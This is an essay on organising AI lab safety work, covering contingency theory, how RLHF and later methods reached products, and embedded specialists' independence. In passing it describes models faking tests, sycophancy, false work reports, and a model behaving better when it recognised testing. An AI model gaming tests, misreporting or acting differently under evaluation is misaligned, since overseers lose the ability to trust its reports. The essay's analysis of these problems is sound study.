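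The hub can also take up too much of the spokes' time. If it requires a two-hour assessment of every significant change and a team makes 15 in a week, the team's spoke spends 30 hours on forms and has little time left to examine the model. Microsoft's sorting questions are one remedy. The hub could also drop an old requirement whenever it adds a new one, but hubs rarely have much reason to do this because people may blame them for a missing rule but not for the time engineers lose to paperwork.

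Critics also say that a hub tends to write policies that nobody follows. Its members work mostly with lawyers, executives and other policy writers, and a standard that satisfies all of them can be too vague to guide decisions. The former Microsoft employee's account is evidence that this happens even in a company that takes its principles seriously enough to staff an office for them. Involving engineers in the drafting, as Microsoft has now done, should help, but engineers under pressure can still ignore a policy they helped write.

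A lab can test a standard with little effort before relying on it. It could give five engineers from different teams the text and a description of a real fault, such as the faked tests, and ask each of them whether the model may be released. If they disagree, the standard won't help a spoke two weeks before a launch. The hub should also count the exceptions that executives sign. If a strict standard has covered hundreds of releases without anyone requesting an exception, the hub should check whether the teams are reading it.

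## What organization theory says about specialist groups

Companies had trouble connecting specialists with the people who use their work long before AI labs existed. A chemical company's researchers may need five years to develop a new plastic, while its factory managers worry about this week's output and its sales staff about next month's orders. Lawrence and Lorsch (1967) studied how such companies got their departments to work together, and argued in *Organization and environment* that a company in a fast-changing industry needs departments that think differently from each other and also cooperate closely. Their work belongs to contingency theory, which holds that the best structure for a company depends on its circumstances.

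### Differentiation and integration

Lawrence and Lorsch used "differentiation" to mean how much managers in different departments differ in the way they think and work, not just the division into departments. They looked at four differences. Managers may have different goals, such as low costs or scientific discovery. They may have different time horizons, depending on how soon they see the results of their work. They may differ in interpersonal style, with some caring most about finishing a task and others about staying on good terms with colleagues. Departments also differ in formality, or how much they rely on rules, fixed procedures and frequent reviews.

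Integration is how well departments that depend on each other work together. Two departments can argue every week and still be well integrated if they reach decisions that both then carry out.

Each of these makes the other harder to achieve. A researcher who thinks in years and a factory manager who thinks in days will tend to misread each other, so the researcher seems impractical and the manager short-sighted. A company can reduce the friction by giving both the same targets, deadlines and meetings, but the researcher will then probably stop working on anything that takes five years.

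### The ten companies

The two researchers first reported on six companies in the article *Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations* (1967). They used questionnaires and interviews with senior executives to compare each company's sales, production and research departments, according to a summary by the podcast Talking About Organizations. All six made plastics, an industry in which science and markets changed quickly. The book added two food companies and two container makers. The container business was much more stable, since customers mostly wanted prompt delivery and consistent quality, and the food business fell in between.

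Lawrence and Lorsch measured time horizons by asking managers how much time they spent on matters that would affect profits within a month, within a year or later. They calculated differentiation from the gaps between departments on this and the other three dimensions. To measure integration, they asked executives to rate the relations between each pair of departments. They judged a company's performance by changes in its profits and sales over five years and by the share of its sales that came from new products.

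Within the plastics companies, the departments that differed most tended to have the worst relations. Yet the most successful plastics companies were both highly differentiated and highly integrated. The better container company was also highly integrated, but its departments differed much less, and its top executives knew enough about the business to settle most questions themselves.

AI labs are more like the plastics companies. Training methods change within months and some safety research takes years, so a chief executive can't know enough to settle every technical dispute. If the findings apply to labs at all, they imply that a lab shouldn't try to make its safety researchers think like its product engineers.

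### The integrator

Successful companies could combine the two partly because they gave some people the job of connecting departments. Mintzberg's *The Structuring of Organizations*, a synthesis of research on how companies work, reports Lawrence and Lorsch's finding that the successful ones among these people owed their influence to specialized knowledge rather than status. Their goals, time horizons and interpersonal style were also about midway between those of the departments they linked, which presumably helped each side take them seriously.

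Lawrence and Lorsch also found that the most successful companies relied more on confrontation to settle conflicts than the others did. In confrontation, people bring a disagreement into the open and work on it until they find a solution. Lawrence and Lorsch distinguished this from forcing, in which the more powerful side imposes its choice, and smoothing, in which everyone avoids the subject to keep the peace.

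Mintzberg describes how purchase engineers, employed by some purchasing departments, used their knowledge to gain influence. They reported to purchasing but spent most of their time in the engineering department, helping engineers choose components, write specifications and get parts delivered quickly. Because the engineers found this help useful, the purchase engineers could raise purchasing's concerns before a design was finished and hard to change. A safety specialist could gain influence in the same way by helping a post-training team repair its reward checkers.

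An integrator may also need formal powers. Mintzberg, drawing on the management scholar Jay Galbraith, describes how a company can extend these powers in stages. At first the integrator only approves decisions departments have already made, such as their budgets. Next she drafts the budgets, which the departments must approve. Finally, she controls the money and pays departments for using their resources. An integrator at a lab might begin by approving finished training plans, then write the plans' safety tests herself, and eventually hold a reserve of compute to give teams for retraining faulty models. With that reserve, the researcher who found the faked tests could have offered the post-training team chips for the ten-day rerun, though the team would still have missed its release date.

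### Rating a safety group and a post-training team

Suppose a lab has a group of 20 researchers who study whether models deceive their testers, and a post-training team that improves the next model. The ratings below are invented, but each follows from the group's work.

| | Safety research group | Post-training team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Learn how models deceive, even if the answer delays a product | Make the next model better by its release date | Large |
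| Time horizon | Two to four years | Six weeks | Large |
| Interpersonal style | Argue about a result for as long as it takes | Stay on good terms, because dozens of people must share one model | Moderate |
| Formality | A loose plan and a yearly review | A shared schedule, daily test scores and sign-offs | Large |

Before trying to narrow these gaps, the lab should ask whether the work requires them, and here it mostly does. Nobody can learn in six weeks whether a method for detecting deception will work on models two generations away, and a post-training team that argued about each result for months would never release anything. The lab should also ask how much the groups depend on each other. Here they depend on each other heavily, because the researchers' methods protect nobody until the post-training team uses them, and the researchers need recent models to experiment on. The successful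 plastics companies put the most effort into integration when the gaps between groups were large and the groups depended heavily on each other.

If the lab moved the researchers into the post-training team and let its manager set their priorities, the gaps between the two groups would shrink. After a year the researchers would probably plan in weeks too. Executives who rated relations between the groups would say they had greatly improved, but hardly anyone would still be studying deception in future models.

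If the lab instead separates the researchers and gives them no link to the team, the gaps remain but the researchers' work may be wasted. They could spend eight months on a test for a training method that the team abandoned in the second month. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Integrating the Enterprise* describes similar trouble at large companies that split themselves into small, independent units. Some became faster and more innovative, but the units' managers had little reason to share what they knew, particularly when they were evaluated mainly on their own unit's performance. The head of a safety research group would be in the same position if the lab judged her only by her group's publications.

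Lawrence and Lorsch's findings support keeping the research group and adding perhaps two integrators, which comes close to a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The integrators would plan a few months ahead. They would need to know enough about deception to judge the group's methods, and enough about training to turn one into an experiment the team could run this week. They would also tell the researchers when an idea would slow training too much for the team to use it. Such people are rare, and Mintzberg noted that companies did not yet know how to train them.

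The advice changes for other kinds of safety work, such as testing whether the next model refuses dangerous requests. Specialists who do this see their results within a few weeks, as the post-training team does. They have less need for a different time horizon or a looser way of working, so the lab would lose little expertise by placing them in that team. It might still want them elsewhere if it doubts that they could criticize their own manager's model, but the four dimensions don't measure this kind of independence.

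### Weaknesses in the evidence

Lawrence and Lorsch studied only ten companies. In the food and container industries, they could compare only one stronger company with one weaker one. Even if integration had no effect on performance, there would be a one in four chance that the stronger company had the higher integration score in both industries. The six plastics companies allow a better comparison, but they may also have differed in many other ways, such as product quality or leadership skill.

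Success may also have improved the integration scores. Rosenzweig (2007) describes the halo effect, in which people who know that a company is making money judge its less tangible qualities more favorably. He cites experiments by Barry Staw in which group members described their group quite differently depending on whether they believed it had performed well. Executives at a profitable plastics company could therefore have rated relations between their departments highly because business was good. The halo effect explains the differentiation scores less well, because Lawrence and Lorsch calculated those from gaps between departments and did not ask executives whether large gaps were good. The evidence for separate ways of thinking is thus somewhat more reliable than the evidence for close cooperation.

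*Structural Contingency Revisited* notes that early studies, including this one, supported contingency theory but later ones did not do so consistently, although management textbooks continued to teach it. Claudia Schoonhoven's *Problems with Contingency Theory* (1981), a study of hospital operating rooms, found more complicated relationships than the theory's simple statements implied and criticized those statements as vague. Because of this vagueness, if a lab follows the theory's advice and its safety work still fails, a defender of the theory can always say that the lab's departments differed too much or too little.

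The finding about conflict is the most doubtful. Fry, Kidron and colleagues (1980), in *A Constructive Replication of the Lawrence and Lorsch Conflict Resolution Methodology*, gave the original questions to another sample of managers to see whether their answers fell into the same three ways of handling conflict. They tried several statistical methods and found no clear pattern, so they seriously doubted whether the questions measured conflict resolution at all. Confrontation may still be the best way to settle a dispute, but the 1967 study is weak evidence for that.

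The study measured commercial success, so it would be of limited use for judging safety work even if every result had held up. An AI lab can increase its sales with a product that harms people, at least for a while. Grok became more popular during its image scandal, so that month might have looked like a success on a measure based on sales or new products. A plastics company that ignores its researchers eventually has nothing new to sell, so its profits give some indication of whether it listened to them, but a lab that ignores its safety researchers may go on making money for years.

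### Specialists whose job is to object

Lawrence and Lorsch treated conflict between departments mainly as a coordination problem. Sales, production and research see different parts of a problem, and if they share what they know, they can find the best answer for the company. Many disputes between safety staff and engineers are like this. For example, an engineer who learns that her checker rewards faked tests will usually want to fix it.

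Some disputes continue after everyone has the facts. In the faked-tests case, the product lead and the safety researcher could agree about what the model does and how long retraining would take, and still disagree about whether to delay, because they weigh the harm against the release date differently. An integrator can make sure they understand each other, but someone still has to decide whether to delay.

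*Central perspective and debates in organization theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) describes a related split among scholars. Some see an organization as a neutral instrument for achieving a goal, and others see it as an expression of vested interests and who holds power in society. Astley and Van de Ven did not expect either side to win. Advice about integration is easier to accept on the first view. On the second view, a lab's executives and investors decide what counts as a good solution, and a safety group that cooperates well may simply be helping them get what they want.

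Mintzberg borrows an example from Leonard Sayles, another management scholar, that shows how this can happen without bad faith. Ellen Fisher, a product manager, has to bring a new soap to market. The head of market research wants to run the standard test in two cities, but Fisher objects because it would delay the launch past September 1 and could cost the company a large chain-store customer. Her job is to weigh his objections against her need for a strong start. This is reasonable for soap, since the company itself loses money if customers dislike the product. A lab that makes its integrator responsible for the launch is likewise asking that person to bargain away some of the safety tests, but many of the people who would suffer from skipping them have no part in the negotiation.

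Other research gives more weight to formal power than Lawrence and Lorsch did. *Professional Pluralism in an Industrial Organization* describes technology companies in which specialist groups compete for limited resources. It concludes that in large, complex projects, specialists' interests are protected by the formal authority of the executive responsible for them, not by their profession. This fits OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose members had plenty of specialized knowledge but could not get the chips they asked for. Specialists' knowledge may persuade an engineer to change a reward signal, but it doesn't oblige an executive to give them compute that another team wants.

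Mintzberg also recounts the case of Rees, an accountant who worked in a factory but kept close links with the company's head office. The head of one division wanted to drop a bonus scheme for maintenance work and had persuaded another manager, who argued for this at a meeting. Rees had no formal authority over the matter, but he said that the head office had introduced the scheme and the factory was going to make it work. By the next morning, managers were telephoning a colleague to apologize that they could no longer help him, given Rees's position. Rees was closer to the head office than to the factory, and his colleagues gave way because they thought he spoke for the head office. He may or may not have been right about the bonuses, and a safety specialist with the same backing could also win an argument when she was wrong.

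A lab might therefore do better to give the two jobs to different people. Mintzberg lists a strong need for affiliation, roughly a wish to belong and be liked, among the qualities of a good integrator. This trait would help someone who has to persuade an engineer to try another experiment, but would hinder someone who may have to tell colleagues two weeks before a launch that their model isn't ready.

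## Whether safety research done in separate groups reaches the models

A safety research group can do excellent work that never changes a model. Critics of standalone groups call this isolation. They expect it even when the researchers are capable and well funded, because people who don't have to release anything can lose touch with the needs of those who do.

Separate safety groups may choose problems that the training teams don't have. For years, researchers tested language models largely on public collections of tasks that a computer can score. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted a sample of requests from OpenAI's customers and found that less than a fifth were for classification and question answering, while more than half were for writing and brainstorming. Models trained on two of the public collections handled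 customers' requests slightly worse than a model trained on examples that contractors had written for such requests.

A separate group may also have to experiment on small models, where a method may work but then fail on a large model, or look useless only because the model is too small. Christiano (2023), who led some of the safety work at OpenAI, told a reader of *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he had expected methods for breaking hard questions into easier ones to show interesting results on a smaller version of GPT-3. He was wrong about the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred.

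Even a good method often reaches the training team only as a paper. An engineer then has to reimplement the method for a system with thousands of chips, find settings that suit a much larger model, and check that it hasn't made something else worse. She probably won't start if this would take two months and her manager plans six weeks ahead.

RLHF, which began as research on the safety of future AI systems, is the best counterexample.

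### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems to do things that people can recognize but can't easily define in a formula, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a score:

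probability that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The robot practised with these scores as its reward, and the contractors then compared clips of its latest attempts. The robot learned the backflip from about an hour of human feedback. Across the experiments, people had to judge less than 1% of what the systems did.

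Three of the six researchers worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, and neither company sold a chatbot at the time. Paul Christiano, at OpenAI, saw RLHF as a first step towards methods that would help people supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't judge unaided. But most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on human judgements would be too expensive to be practical. He considered simulating the judgements, until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real ones would be more convincing.

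Applying the method to language took much longer than Christiano had planned. He tried it in 2017 with Alec Radford, who later developed the first GPT models, but the prototype wasn't promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team in 2018 and had to build much of the infrastructure while colleagues were developing GPT-2.

The team's first results were mixed, and would have given a product manager in 2019 little reason to want the method. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style, and people preferred its text to the original model's about 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries, where after 60,000 comparisons the model had mainly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because raters could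 quickly confirm that a copied sentence was accurate. When choosing among four summaries, the raters agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time.

Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked on the quality of the ratings in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgements. Raters now agreed with researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the new model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The new model's summaries were longer, which explained some of its advantage, but most of the advantage remained after the researchers controlled for length. A company could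 now see a commercial reason to use RLHF, because a small model trained with it could summarize better than a much larger model trained without it.

Some members of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's commercial models, and this work became a separate team led by Ryan Lowe. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the original group. The two teams produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

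About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to requests and ranked the model's own answers. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate the samples, then trained a reward model on the rankings, and finally used reinforcement learning to raise the model's scores. As in the earlier language studies, they subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the starting model:

reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

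A larger β keeps the two models closer together. Without the penalty, the new model may learn to write nonsense that scores well.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarizing, where answers should use only the supplied text. It produced toxic text about 25% less often when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests for bias.

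Ouyang and colleagues could also answer the objections that a product manager was likely to raise. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute that GPT-3 had needed. The training at first made the model worse at some standard tests, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax, but they removed most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data.

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models its default in January 2022, after more than a year of testing with customers. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first time the company's alignment research had reached its product. The models that customers received used the same human feedback as the research models but a slightly different training method, so the research was modified on its way to the product.

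ChatGPT came from another team, the reinforcement learning group that OpenAI cofounder John Schulman had turned towards language models after seeing GPT-3. He told the podcaster Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that instruction following had become the company's flagship reinforcement learning project because the instruction-following models were going into production. His team spent most of 2022 on a chat assistant and eventually combined its data with the instruction data. Chat made the raters' job easier because people already had an idea of how a helpful robot should behave.

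Schulman told Manke, in an interview for the University of California, that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT before its release, because the company had already trained the stronger GPT-4. Within a year of the release, RLHF had become central across the industry, and Cohere, which had doubted it, was trying hard to hire engineers who could build it, according to Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (2023).

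RLHF shows that a separate group's research can reach a product, but it does not show that the group can stay separate in the process. Radford, who worked on the GPT models, co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 studies, and Lowe and his colleagues themselves applied the method to the commercial models. An embedded specialist could hardly have started the work, since OpenAI had no commercial language model in 2017. But once it had customers, someone had to work with the staff who served them. A lab that wants to repeat this success should probably protect research at the beginning and expect some of the researchers to follow it to the product teams.

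### Constitutional AI, deliberative alignment and interpretability

Other safety methods reached products sooner. Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022 and released Claude, a chatbot trained with this method, in March 2023. In Constitutional AI, a model answers harmful requests, criticizes and rewrites its answers according to written principles, and trains on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmfulness.

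Three months is a very short time, but Anthropic had earlier work to build on. Amodei, its chief executive, had co-written the RLHF studies of 2017, 2019 and 2020, and Constitutional AI relied on a model trained with something like RLHF, as Interconnects pointed out. Constitutional AI also had commercial advantages, because it needed fewer human ratings and produced a model that could explain its objections to a request instead of answering evasively.

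Some of the method's originators have continued to work on it. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and then on Constitutional AI at Anthropic, and she was the main author of the much longer constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, lists both human and AI feedback among the training methods.

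In December 2024 OpenAI published a paper on deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model on the text of the company's safety rules and teaches it to work out which rules apply before it answers. OpenAI had already used the method on o1, its first reasoning model. The paper's authors included Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain and Mia Glaese, who all went on to lead safety work at the company, and researchers who had helped build o1. They reported that the model resisted more attempts to get around its rules and refused fewer harmless requests, a change customers would notice. OpenAI also used the method on its gpt-oss models, according to their August 2025 model card.

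Interpretability research has taken longer to reach the models. In October 2023 Anthropic's researchers separated the internal activity of a very small language model into patterns that people could understand, and in May 2024 they did the same with a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In September 2025 Anthropic used interpretability in its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found internal signs that the model recognized when it was being tested. When they suppressed these signs, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour in ordinary tests was partly a response to being tested.

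That finding is valuable, but researchers used the method to inspect the model, not to train it, and the interpretability specialists still had to do much of the work themselves. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders, one of the field's most popular tools, with much simpler detectors. In 2025 it reported that the simple detectors were better at spotting harmful requests, and it reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. A group that never tested its tools on a practical task might have kept improving the less effective one.

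| Method | Main early paper | First major use with a released model | Who continued the work | What the product gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017, on games and robots | January 2022, as OpenAI's default | A team that split from the research group, then the ChatGPT team | Better answers from smaller models |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023 | Anthropic's researchers, including some originators | Fewer human ratings and fewer evasive answers |
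| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | o1, before the paper | OpenAI's safety and training staff | Fewer needless refusals |
| Interpretability | October 2023, on a very small model | September 2025, in a pre-release assessment | Mostly the interpretability researchers | Little that customers would notice |

Labs have sped up their adoption of safety research less than the dates suggest. A lab can work on a method for a year before publishing, or publish only after the product is out, as OpenAI did with deliberative alignment. The later methods could also use systems built for RLHF. Still, the Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment researchers worked from an early stage with the people training the next model, which probably saved some of the years that RLHF had needed.

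### Methods that only cost something

RLHF, Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment all made products more useful as well as safer. This fits Ouyang and colleagues' prediction that a method with a high alignment tax might not be adopted. If they are right, a separate group's research will spread mainly when customers also want the result.

InstructGPT shows how this can affect which parts of a single method a lab adopts. RLHF can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests as well as to follow ordinary ones, but Ouyang and colleagues let their model give harmful answers when users asked for them and left refusals for later research. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than the original GPT-3. OpenAI used filters and reviewed customers' applications to limit misuse, but customers still received a model that was better at following their instructions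 before they received one that was good at refusing.

Labs sometimes adopt safety methods that barely benefit ordinary customers. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that check conversations for help with dangerous weapons. In early 2025, the research version added about 24% to the compute needed to run the chatbot and slightly increased the number of harmless requests it refused. Anthropic still used such classifiers when it released Claude Opus 4 that May, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make those weapons, and its own policy therefore required stronger protection. Google's safety researchers similarly credit the company's Frontier Safety Framework for its misuse detectors.

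A costly method can therefore spread if somebody with authority requires it. This is a reason to link a research group to the people who write a lab's safety standards, as a hub-and-spoke arrangement can do. The link gives researchers another way to get their methods into the product when a manager has no commercial reason to help. It is only as reliable as the standard, though, and a lab can weaken a standard it wrote for itself.

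Other methods offer no commercial advantage, and no rule requires labs to use them. Christiano hoped that RLHF would lead to debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge a question that would otherwise be too hard. Debate has not spread as widely as RLHF. Christiano acknowledged that most of the follow-up methods hadn't worked well on models of GPT-3's size. A method may be missing from products because it wasn't ready, or because the labs had other priorities and their training teams ignored it.

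Four famous methods are also too few to establish a pattern, and they are famous partly because labs used them. A better test would be to list every method that a lab's safety researchers published in one year, ask product engineers to guess which would improve the product, and check two years later which ones the lab was using. The engineers would have to guess in advance because almost any successful method looks commercially attractive afterwards, including RLHF, even though models trained with it to summarize text in 2019 mostly copied sentences from the source.

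### What happens to the people who invent a method

When a training team adopts a safety method, its inventors have to either stay with it or return to research. Lowe kept working on RLHF as it went into production. Christiano went back to theory and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Leike led the original group and then moved to Superalignment.

If the inventors of a method move with it to the training team, the research group loses the people who best know how to turn an idea into a product, and it may look weaker just after a major success. If they stay behind, the training team can change the method without involving anyone who remembers what it was for.

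RLHF's inventors had foreseen one way this could go wrong. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that training rewards models for exploiting quirks in the rating process. Ouyang and colleagues added in 2022 that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, even if users don't want that. Christiano and Leike had both left OpenAI by the time it added the thumbs-up reward that helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. Their presence might have made no difference, but the earlier research had given the company reason to distrust this use of a descendant of their method.

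A lab could reduce this loss by asking the inventors to review major changes to the reward for a year or two after the handover. It could also lend them to the training team for six months and guarantee them a place in the research group afterwards. Neither measure would help if the inventors had left the company, which is common in this field.

### Did the spread of RLHF make AI safer?

RLHF changed how OpenAI and then its competitors trained their models, but safety researchers disagree about whether the change was for the better. Christiano defended his work on RLHF in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, and the argument that followed is a reason not to equate adoption with safety.

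His main claim was that researchers need to put simple solutions into practice before they can make much progress on harder problems. Until somebody built RLHF, nobody could study how it failed, and few people would fund a remedy for failures they hadn't seen. Many of the more ambitious proposals also use the same parts, especially a reward model that learns from expensive human judgements. He did not think all research on RLHF was worthwhile, and wanted researchers to show that their work dealt with an important way AI could go wrong.

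Critics replied that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training the model to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

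Schulman's later accounts mostly support Christiano. He told Manke that ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, though he also thought it made things up slightly less. He told Patel that someone could have come fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but only through several rounds of people correcting the model's answers. Those corrections are also human feedback, so a company would still have needed much of what Christiano's group had learned about collecting it.

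Christiano's and the critic's estimates were closer than their tone suggested. Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be 2 to 5% of a year's investment in AI, broadly defined, and guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Neither could measure this, and both were estimating the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, of which RLHF was only a part.

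Another objection is that RLHF hides problems without solving them. It rewards answers that look good to a rater, so a model may learn to conceal a fault instead of correcting it, and a company may then stop looking for a deeper solution. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models trained without RLHF, and that RLHF would supply realistic examples of models misleading their supervisors. GPT-4o's flattery was a mild example, which supports his reply, but users could easily see it. A fault that neither raters nor users could recognize would test the objection better.

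A third critic argued that the work could not have been worth doing, because if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers had achieved nothing, and if not, they had sped up a dangerous technology. Christiano replied that doing something earlier or better can matter even if others would have done it eventually, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. His logic is right, but his defence implies that the group had less influence than the history of RLHF suggests, because he believed that other people, including Schulman, would have developed RLHF or something equally good once it mattered commercially.

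If so, the group mainly gave the field a few extra years of experience with a method companies were going to want. A separate group is harder to replace when it works on something that no product team would attempt for a long time. Such research has the weakest commercial case for adoption, so a lab that judges safety researchers by how quickly their methods reach the product will push them towards work its engineers might have done anyway.

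## Whether embedded safety staff keep their independence

Researchers who want to get a method into a product usually have to work with the people who build it, as RLHF's inventors did. Critics of embedding worry that this closeness leads to capture when a specialist's job is to check the product. They expect her to gradually adopt the product team's goals and judgements, until she sees a model much as her manager does. This can happen even when everyone means well.

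### How capture happens

Embedded safety staff often begin to lose their independence when they share a deadline with their team. A hypothetical safety specialist joins a team building a coding model. She works late with the others in the month before launch and comes to want the launch as much as they do. In her performance review, the manager praises her for two faults she fixed quickly and calls her long memo about a third "not a priority". She learns which kind of objection helps her career, even though he isn't threatening her.

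An embedded safety staff member relies on her colleagues for information. She can't read every change to the code, so she asks the engineers which ones matter. When a test gives an odd result, the person best able to explain it is usually the engineer whose change caused it. Most of his explanations are right, so over time she checks fewer of them.

An embedded safety researcher's sense of what counts as a serious problem may shift over time, because she compares each model with the last one. Suppose the model falsely reports its work in 1% of sessions when she arrives, and she accepts each new version if that rate has risen by no more than a fifth. After six releases the rate could triple to about 3% without anyone having proposed an increase that large.

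Under overt pressure, such as a manager's order to drop an objection, a specialist still thinks she is right and can complain or resign. A captured specialist has no reason to complain or resign because she agrees with the decision.

Capture is hard to distinguish from honest persuasion. A newcomer may find a fault alarming until an engineer shows her that another part of the system makes it harmless, and she should then change her mind. To look for the difference, a lab could ask specialists from four teams to rate the severity of the same twenty old faults, five from each team. If specialists consistently rate their own team's faults as milder than the others do, the lab should ask why. They may know about a safeguard that the others don't, or they may have got used to the faults.

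### Finance controllers

The closest parallel that researchers have measured comes from accounting. Large companies often place a finance specialist, called a controller, in each business unit. The controller helps the unit's manager make decisions but must also report the unit's performance truthfully to head office, even if the manager's bonus depends on that report. An embedded safety specialist has much the same duties.

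Making the duty to head office a bigger part of the controller's job may not fix this divided loyalty. For *Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers*, Maas and Matějka (2009) interviewed people in the field and then surveyed 134 controllers. Controllers whose jobs put more emphasis on that duty faced more conflicting demands (role conflict) and were less clear about their duties (role ambiguity). Role conflict and role ambiguity were both associated with more misreporting of data in the controller's unit.

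Maas and Matějka argue that controllers under this strain become more tolerant of misreporting. This may be because a manager who sees the controller as head office's informer will share less with her, and she may let small distortions pass to regain his trust.

The survey can't show what caused what. Head office may emphasize truthful reporting most in the units where it already suspects trouble. A stronger tie to the centre could also discourage misreporting directly, and the net result depends on both effects:

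total effect = direct effect + (effect on role conflict × effect of role conflict on misreporting)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stronger tie to the centre raises role conflict by 0.3 points, and each point of conflict raises misreporting by 0.5. The added conflict then raises misreporting by 0.15. If the tie also directly reduces misreporting by 0.25, the net effect is a reduction of 0.10, less than half of what the company expected. The finding is therefore a reason to address role conflict as well, and does not show that ties to the centre are useless.

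Emphasizing the controller's duties to the unit instead would not help either. *Why Controllers Compromise on their Fiduciary Duties* (Eskenazi, Hartmann and Rietdijk, 2016) cites an earlier study by Indjejikian and Matějka that linked more emphasis on those duties to more slack, or padding, in a unit's budget.

A later survey also gives little support to reporting lines as a remedy. *What makes a good controller?* (Bouwens, 2021) analysed 177 responses and found that role conflict was associated with more "EM", presumably earnings management, in which managers adjust the accounts to show the profit they want. Accountability to a higher department had no significant link with EM. Controllers with more influence reported less EM and were less likely to leave. Bouwens concluded that controllers can do what companies expect of them only where the organization tolerates dissent. Honest companies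 may be more willing to listen to their controllers, so a lab can't assume that more influence would produce more honesty.

### Who gives in

An experiment offers better evidence about cause, though on a narrower question. Hartmann (2014), in *Finance*, describes how researchers gave controllers a story about Splash, a business unit that makes soft drinks and ice cream. Its manager and controller both believe it can earn a 13.5% return next year. The manager has just had a bad year and asks for a budget target of 11%, which the controller could justify only with unrealistic estimates. Head office is very unlikely to find out. The researchers asked how likely the fictional controller was to agree.

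The experiment varied how involved the controller was in the unit's strategy and how hard the manager pushed, and it also measured participants' personalities. Participants were more likely to expect the controller to go along with the manager when he was closely involved and under strong pressure, and when they were inclined to give in to powerful people. According to Eskenazi and colleagues' summary of what seems to be the same research, close involvement was a particular problem for controllers with that kind of personality. If so, embedding may compromise some specialists much more than others.

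The fictional controller knows the estimates are false, so the experiment is about giving in to pressure. It can't show whether, after five years at Splash, he would come to believe 11% was realistic.

Eskenazi and colleagues looked for a biological reason why some controllers give in. They recorded the brain activity of 29 experienced controllers watching emotional facial expressions, and asked them about six situations in which a manager wanted them to misreport. Controllers whose brains responded more strongly to the expressions were more inclined to comply when the manager had a personal motive, such as a bonus. The researchers found no such link when the manager was trying to help the organization, for instance by saving a valuable project.

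This study was small, and labs shouldn't use brain scans to select staff. But its findings are another reason to give the integrator's job and the job of objecting to different people.

A fully independent controller may not hear about decisions until managers have made them, while an involved one can head off problems, according to research reviewed by Steens, de Bont and Roozen in *Influence of governance regime on controller roles*. In their own experiment, 73 supervisory board members preferred controllers who were good at both jobs, whether the company's governance rules were strict or loose. The experiment did not measure how many people can do both. Vijay Sathe, who studied controllers in the 1980s, considered dividing the two jobs between two people but thought one strong controller was better.

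### Boeing's certifiers

Some Boeing employees are in a similar position to embedded safety staff, and their mistakes can kill people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, authorizes them to do part of this work on its behalf. They are responsible to the FAA for their approvals, but Boeing pays them.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its staff about this arrangement. According to the House Transportation Committee, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The New Daily (2020) described the 39% as employees who represented the FAA. Bloomberg reported that the survey covered several airliners and that Congress got it from an individual, not Boeing.

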